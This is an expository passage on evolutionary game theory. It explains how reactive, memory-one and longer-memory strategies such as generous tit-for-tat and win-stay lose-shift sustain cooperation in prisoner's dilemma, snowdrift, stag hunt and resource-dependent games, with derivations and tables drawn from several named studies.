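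Whether the bias toward extreme probabilities is realistic depends on how people come up with new strategies. Simple rules such as "always return a favour" correspond to extreme probabilities. But pushing the bias to the limit would be a mistake. When every probability was either 0.0001 or 0.9999, memory-two players still did well in all types of game, but memory-one players did not, because they could no longer forgive some defections and punish others.

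### Snowdrift and stag hunt games

Nowak applied the same process to other two-player games, fixing the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0 while varying the payoffs for a lone cooperator and a lone defector. In a stag hunt, each player does best by making the same move as the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria even in a single round. In a snowdrift game, each player does best by making the opposite move. The game is named after two drivers whose road is blocked by snow, where each would rather let the other shovel but would shovel alone if necessary.

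With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in every stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma. They reached it in many stag hunts even with 100 players and a rate of 0.01%. They did not reach it in most snowdrift games, because full cooperation is often not the best outcome there. For example, if a lone cooperator earns 2, a lone defector earns 4, and two cooperators earn 1 each, then two players who take turns cooperating earn an average of 3.

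When players take turns, one cooperates while the other defects, and they either swap roles every round or keep them for a long stretch until an error makes them switch. Populations that started with random memory-one strategies usually ended up with the second pattern. In the efficient version of this strategy, a player tosses a coin whenever both players have made the same move, which soon leaves one cooperating and the other defecting.

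In the example, however, the defector's role has the higher payoff. A mutant who always defects after both players have made the same move gets that role against the residents, so it spreads. Once everyone does this, two players who both defect keep defecting until one of them makes an error. Nowak calls this the "Hold-trap". Players who swap roles every round get the maximum payoff and can resist mutants, but they cannot invade a population in the trap.

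Populations that began with swapping strategies kept the maximum payoff in every game, so memory-one strategies can sustain the best outcome even in games where populations evolving from a random start don't reach it. With memory-two strategies, populations of 1,000 reached the maximum payoff in all 289 games that Nowak tested.

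## Do the results hold when players remember more or the game changes?

Reactive players remember only their partner's last move. People usually remember their own last move too, and often several earlier rounds. More memory lets a player forgive in more ways, but a cooperative equilibrium still requires that players lose at least as much as they gain by defecting.

### Remembering one's own move

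A memory-one strategy has four probabilities, p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, where the first subscript is the player's own move. A reactive strategy (p, q) is the special case (p, q, p, q). Some memory-one strategies have no reactive equivalent. Glynatsi and colleagues give the example of win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov), which is (1, 0, 0, 1).

A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs, and otherwise switches. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player stays after earning 3 or 2 and switches after earning 0 or −1.

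Suppose two such players are cooperating and player 1 defects by mistake. Player 1 earns 3 and defects again, while player 2 earns −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0 and switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the mistake. With 1% errors, the pair cooperates about 97% of the time and each player earns an average of 1.94 per round, nearly as much as two generous tit-for-tat players would.

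Win-stay, lose-shift also keeps out unconditional cooperators (ALLC), which do well among TFT players. After a mistaken defection against ALLC, a win-stay, lose-shift player earns 3 and keeps defecting until either player makes another mistake. With 1% errors, the win-stay, lose-shift player defects half the time and earns 2.47 per round, while the ALLC player earns 0.51. Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to ALLD, because it cooperates every second round and loses 0.5 per round on average, while the defector earns 1.5.

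### What a memory-one partner has to do

Akin found all the memory-one partner strategies in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the donation game, a strategy with p_CD below 1 is a partner if it opens with cooperation and meets three conditions:

- p_CC = 1
- (1 − p_CD)/p_DD is at least c/(b − c)
- (1 − p_CD)/p_DC is at least c/b

If p_DD or p_DC is zero, the condition that contains it holds automatically.

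We can derive the two ratios by comparing an opponent's gain before retaliation with its loss during retaliation. A player with p_CC = 1 stops cooperating only after being exploited, with probability 1 − p_CD each time. So the opponent exploits the player 1/(1 − p_CD) times on average before each spell of retaliation, gaining c each time compared with mutual cooperation.

The loss depends on what the opponent does during the spell. If it keeps defecting, the spell lasts 1/p_DD rounds on average, and the opponent earns b − c less than usual in each. If it cooperates throughout, the spell lasts 1/p_DC rounds on average, and the opponent earns b less in each. The two ratios express the requirement that the gain not exceed the loss in either case. An opponent that mixes the two responses can do no better than the more profitable of them.

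For a strategy (1, q), p_CD and p_DD both equal q and p_DC is 1, so both ratios give the generosity threshold, q ≤ 1 − c/b. For win-stay, lose-shift, p_CD and p_DC are 0 and p_DD is 1, so the conditions reduce to 1 ≥ c/(b − c), or b ≥ 2c. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, ALLD earns 0.75 against win-stay, lose-shift players, who earn 0.5 with each other. Generous tit-for-tat players with q up to 1/3 can still sustain cooperation in that game.

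The conditions also separate kinds of forgiveness that a reactive player has to treat alike. The table gives the highest values of p_DC and p_DD that a partner can have for b = 3 and c = 1:

| p_CD (tolerating exploitation) | Highest p_DC | Highest p_DD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A player who retaliates against at least half of defections can always return safely to cooperation in the next round. A player who overlooks nine defections in ten is also safe, but only if they keep defecting for several rounds once they start retaliating. The reactive threshold of 2/3 therefore limits forgiveness overall rather than any single probability.

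Remembering past moves does not make up for poor information about payoffs. When Glynatsi and colleagues repeated their simulations with memory-one strategies, players again cooperated more if they compared average payoffs than if they compared only payoffs from the last round.

### Generous and extortionate players

Generosity also affects how two players divide the loss when cooperation falters. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the opponent does. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) lists ALLD, ALLC, TFT and generous tit-for-tat among them. In the donation game, every reactive strategy has this property, because the equation x = q + r x′ links the two cooperation rates and the payoffs depend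 only on those rates.

The next table compares a generous strategy, (1, 0.4), with an extortionate one, (0.6, 0). Both have a responsiveness of 0.6. As before, b = 3 and c = 1.

| Opponent cooperates | Generous player earns | Its opponent earns | Extortionate player earns | Its opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Half the time | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Never | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

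Mutual cooperation pays each player 2. If payoffs fall short of that, the generous player's shortfall is three times the opponent's. Mutual defection pays 0, and the extortionate player's gain above that is always three times the opponent's. Against either strategy, the opponent earns most by always cooperating. But two generous players earn 2 each, while two extortionate players end up defecting and earn nothing.

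Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which of these strategies last in a population of N players. They call a strategy robust if no single mutant has more than the neutral chance, 1/N, of replacing it. Under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if the opponent's shortfall is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) times the generous player's own. For strategies of the form (1, q), this limits q as follows:

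| Population size | Opponent's smallest share | Highest robust q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.235 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.281 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.286 |

In a large population, the residents must not lose more than twice as much as the mutant when the two meet. The strategy (1, 0.4) is a partner but does not meet this condition. The limit is stricter than the generosity threshold because it must hold against mutants who exploit the residents and still cooperate fully with each other. Constant defectors are easier to resist because they earn nothing when they meet each other. The proof uses only the fact that no mutant can earn more than 2 against other mutants of its kind, so it also covers mutants with long memories.

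Stewart and Plotkin also proved that, with more than two players, robust generous strategies can selectively replace any zero-determinant strategy that does not cooperate fully with itself. They simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players restricted to zero-determinant strategies, with b = 3 and c = 1, and the populations moved from extortion to generosity. When mutants could have any memory-one strategy, populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict, except when the population was very small. Because these strategies occupy a small part of the strategy space, populations could still have spent most of their time elsewhere.

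Robustness does not prevent the neutral drift towards ALLC that lets defectors invade. Win-stay, lose-shift is not robust in this sense, because Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that selection favours over it. In direct contests, though, either it or a generous strategy could do better, depending on the population size, the mutation rate and the other strategies available.

Extortion can still do well against an individual opponent who adapts to it. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), people played against computers that used either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortionate computers earned more than the generous ones when the games were long and the people knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate computers averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. The experiment never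 paired extortionate players with each other, but in a population they meet more often as they spread.

### Remembering several of the partner's moves

Tit-for-two-tats depends on the partner's last two moves, so it is neither reactive nor memory-one. Glynatsi and colleagues, who included Akin, worked out which strategies of this kind are partners. A player who considers the partner's last two moves needs four probabilities, one for each sequence. In the donation game, such a player sustains full cooperation in equilibrium under these conditions:

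- After two cooperative moves, the player always cooperates.
- After one cooperative move and one defection, the probability of cooperating, averaged over the two possible orders, is at most 1 − c/(2b).
- After two defections, it is at most 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limits are 5/6 and 2/3. The first follows from a single defection, which saves the defector 1. The partner remembers the defection for two rounds, first as the latest move and then as the one before. If the partner cooperates with probability u in the first of these rounds and v in the second, the defector's expected loss is 3(1 − u) + 3(1 − v). This loss is at least 1 only if u and v average 5/6 or less. The 2/3 limit keeps permanent defection from raising a player's payoff, as the generosity threshold does for reactive strategies.

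Glynatsi and colleagues derive the same inequality for the first limit by considering an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting. Tit-for-two-tats breaks this limit because it never punishes such an opponent, who earns 2.5 per round. A player can stay within the limit by never retaliating in the round right after a defection and retaliating one time in three in the round after that.

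For longer memories, the rule is simplest for players who only count defections. A partner who remembers n rounds has to lower the probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb) for each defection in memory. For b = 3 and c = 1, the highest probabilities are:

| Defections remembered | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 2 | – | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.67 |

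A player with a longer memory can respond to a defection more mildly in each round but has to keep responding for longer, so the total retaliation is the same. For an isolated defection, the defector must lose one third of an act of cooperation in expectation, whether the retaliation comes at once or over ten rounds.

These conditions hold even if the opponent remembers more than n rounds. The partner's next move depends only on the opponent's last n moves, so nothing else the opponent remembers helps predict it. As with reactive strategies, some best reply is therefore deterministic and depends only on the opponent's own recent moves, here the last n. There are 16 such replies to check for n = 2 and at most 256 for n = 3, compared with four for reactive strategies.

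Each of these replies settles into a repeating sequence of moves, and many of these sequences give the same condition. Against a player who remembers two rounds, for example, cooperating twice and then defecting gives the same condition as alternating between cooperation and defection. It is enough to check two deviations for n = 2 and five for n = 3. There are more conditions in prisoner's dilemmas that are not additive.

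Errors narrow the set of partners, as they did for reactive strategies. If errors are extremely rare, nearly all of these partners remain approximate equilibria, so any gain from deviating is tiny. At a fixed error rate, Glynatsi and colleagues could show only that certain equalizers are cooperative equilibria. For n = 1, the only such equalizer is generous tit-for-tat at the threshold. For longer memories, these equalizers include variants that punish with a delay. Whether any other partners remain equilibria at a fixed error rate is an open question.

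In simulations of 100 players with rare mutations, β = 1 and a benefit of twice the cost, populations cooperated more when players could remember two or three of their partner's moves instead of one. Cooperation was high only when partner strategies were common. Memory had a much weaker effect among players who only counted defections, so it seems to help to know when a defection happened as well as how many there were.

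The evolved strategies also punished recent defections more than older ones, although the equilibrium conditions treat the two alike. Random mutants almost never cooperate with probability exactly 1 after full cooperation, and among strategies that fall slightly short of that, those that retaliate immediately are more resilient.

Memory may help partly because random mutants are more likely to land near a partner. Glynatsi and colleagues compared the volumes of the sets of partners and defectors, where defectors are equilibrium strategies that never cooperate with themselves. At b = 3 and c = 1, the conditions imply that for n = 1 the partners occupy a segment of the square's edges twice as long as the defectors' segment. For n = 2, the partners take up 34 times as much volume as the defectors. For players who only count, the ratio is 10, which is consistent with memory's smaller effect in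 their case.

### Other two-player games

Changing the structure of the donation game can change which kind of generosity is useful. Adding a third action did so by letting players answer a defection with moderate help. Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity*, kept two actions and varied the payoffs across all symmetric games. These include the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the snowdrift game and the harmony game, where cooperating is the better move whatever the partner does.

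They used the 16 memory-one strategies whose probabilities are all close to 0 or 1. Starting from a population with a single strategy, they introduced a small number of players with each of the others and recorded where the population settled. They then tried to invade each new outcome, including stable mixtures, until no new ones appeared. The results depended on the game:

| Game | Where populations usually end up |
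|---|---|
| Harmony | Nearly always ALLC, with win-stay, lose-shift near the prisoner's dilemma |
| Stag hunt | One of several strategies, most often ALLC |
| Prisoner's dilemma, moderate temptation | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| Prisoner's dilemma, high temptation | No lasting winner; Grudge and ALLD are the most common |
| Snowdrift, where a lone cooperator and a lone defector together earn more than two cooperators | Mixtures in which the partners make opposite moves |

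The split within the prisoner's dilemma fits Akin's conditions. In any prisoner's dilemma, win-stay, lose-shift can be a partner only if the gain from defecting, T − R, is no more than the loss from mutual defection, R − P. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both are 2, so ALLD earns as much against win-stay, lose-shift players as they earn with each other. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found no lasting winner in this game, and TFT was again only a temporary step. Populations left ALLD through TFT or a similar strategy, moved to win-stay, lose-shift and then to Grudge, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation, before the cycle began again.

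Their study doesn't test generous tit-for-tat, since none of the 16 strategies forgives some defections and punishes others. The generosity in its title means being content with less than the highest payoff. The researchers classified players who repeat satisfactory moves by how high a payoff they need to be satisfied. Those satisfied only with the highest payoff didn't succeed in any game. They need others to exploit, and once those others have gone, players satisfied with less do better.

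In the snowdrift game, generosity can mean taking turns. Forgiving defections is not enough when opposite moves give a higher total payoff than full cooperation. The stable mixtures include both patterns from Nowak's 2026 simulations, in which players either swap roles every round or keep them until someone makes a mistake.

### When cooperation changes the game

The payoffs may also depend on how people have behaved so far, as with a fishery that shrinks when too many people overfish. In the model of Mandal and colleagues, players with reactive strategies share a resource whose level, m, runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). In their version of the donation game, the benefit of cooperation is higher when the resource is full. The strategies follow adaptive dynamics, and the resource changes at the rate

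dm/dt = m(1 − m)(p + q − 1).

The resource grows when p + q is above 1, which is also when the residents cooperate with each other more than half the time. Exact TFT leaves the resource unchanged. For a strategy (1, q), the growth rate is proportional to q, so generosity allows the resource to recover.

Suppose the cost is 1 and the benefit rises from 2 when the resource is depleted to 3 when it is full. Populations still move along arcs around TFT, but the resource level now affects which way they go. The equations give these outcomes:

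| Starting strategy | Resource starts at 10% | Resource starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | Fills up | Fills up |
| (0.6, 0) | Runs out | Fills up |
| (0.9, 0.5) | Runs out | Fills up |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Runs out | Runs out |

Players at (0.9, 0.3) are generous enough for the resource to grow and strict enough that cooperating is worthwhile even when the benefit is only 2. Any population that starts within about 0.35 of TFT, other than at TFT itself, saves the resource as long as some of it is left at the start. Players at (0.6, 0) initially never forgive defection. If the resource is nearly full, they become more generous before much of it is lost, but if it is nearly empty, they settle at an equalizer where they cooperate only about a quarter of the time.

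The population at (0.9, 0.5) has the opposite problem. Its responsiveness of 0.4 is enough to deter defection at a benefit of 3 but not at a benefit of 2. The generosity threshold is 2/3 when the resource is full and 1/2 when it is depleted, so a level of forgiveness that is safe with a full resource can fail once the resource is depleted.

Mandal and colleagues report that when the population evolves towards strategies like generous tit-for-tat, the resource lasts largely regardless of its starting level. Less generous strategies can also preserve it if it starts high enough. In their example comparing starting levels, however, cooperating is the better move whenever the resource is depleted. That makes recovery easier than in a donation game, where defecting is always tempting.

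Without reciprocity, players ignore what their partners do (p = q), and the model reduces to an earlier one in which the resource can run out, settle at an intermediate level or oscillate, but never stays full. Outside incentives can help. Mandal and colleagues added an institution that rewards people who cooperate with a defector and fines the defector. The reward during a shortage must exceed the cost of cooperating for the resource to escape complete depletion from every starting strategy.
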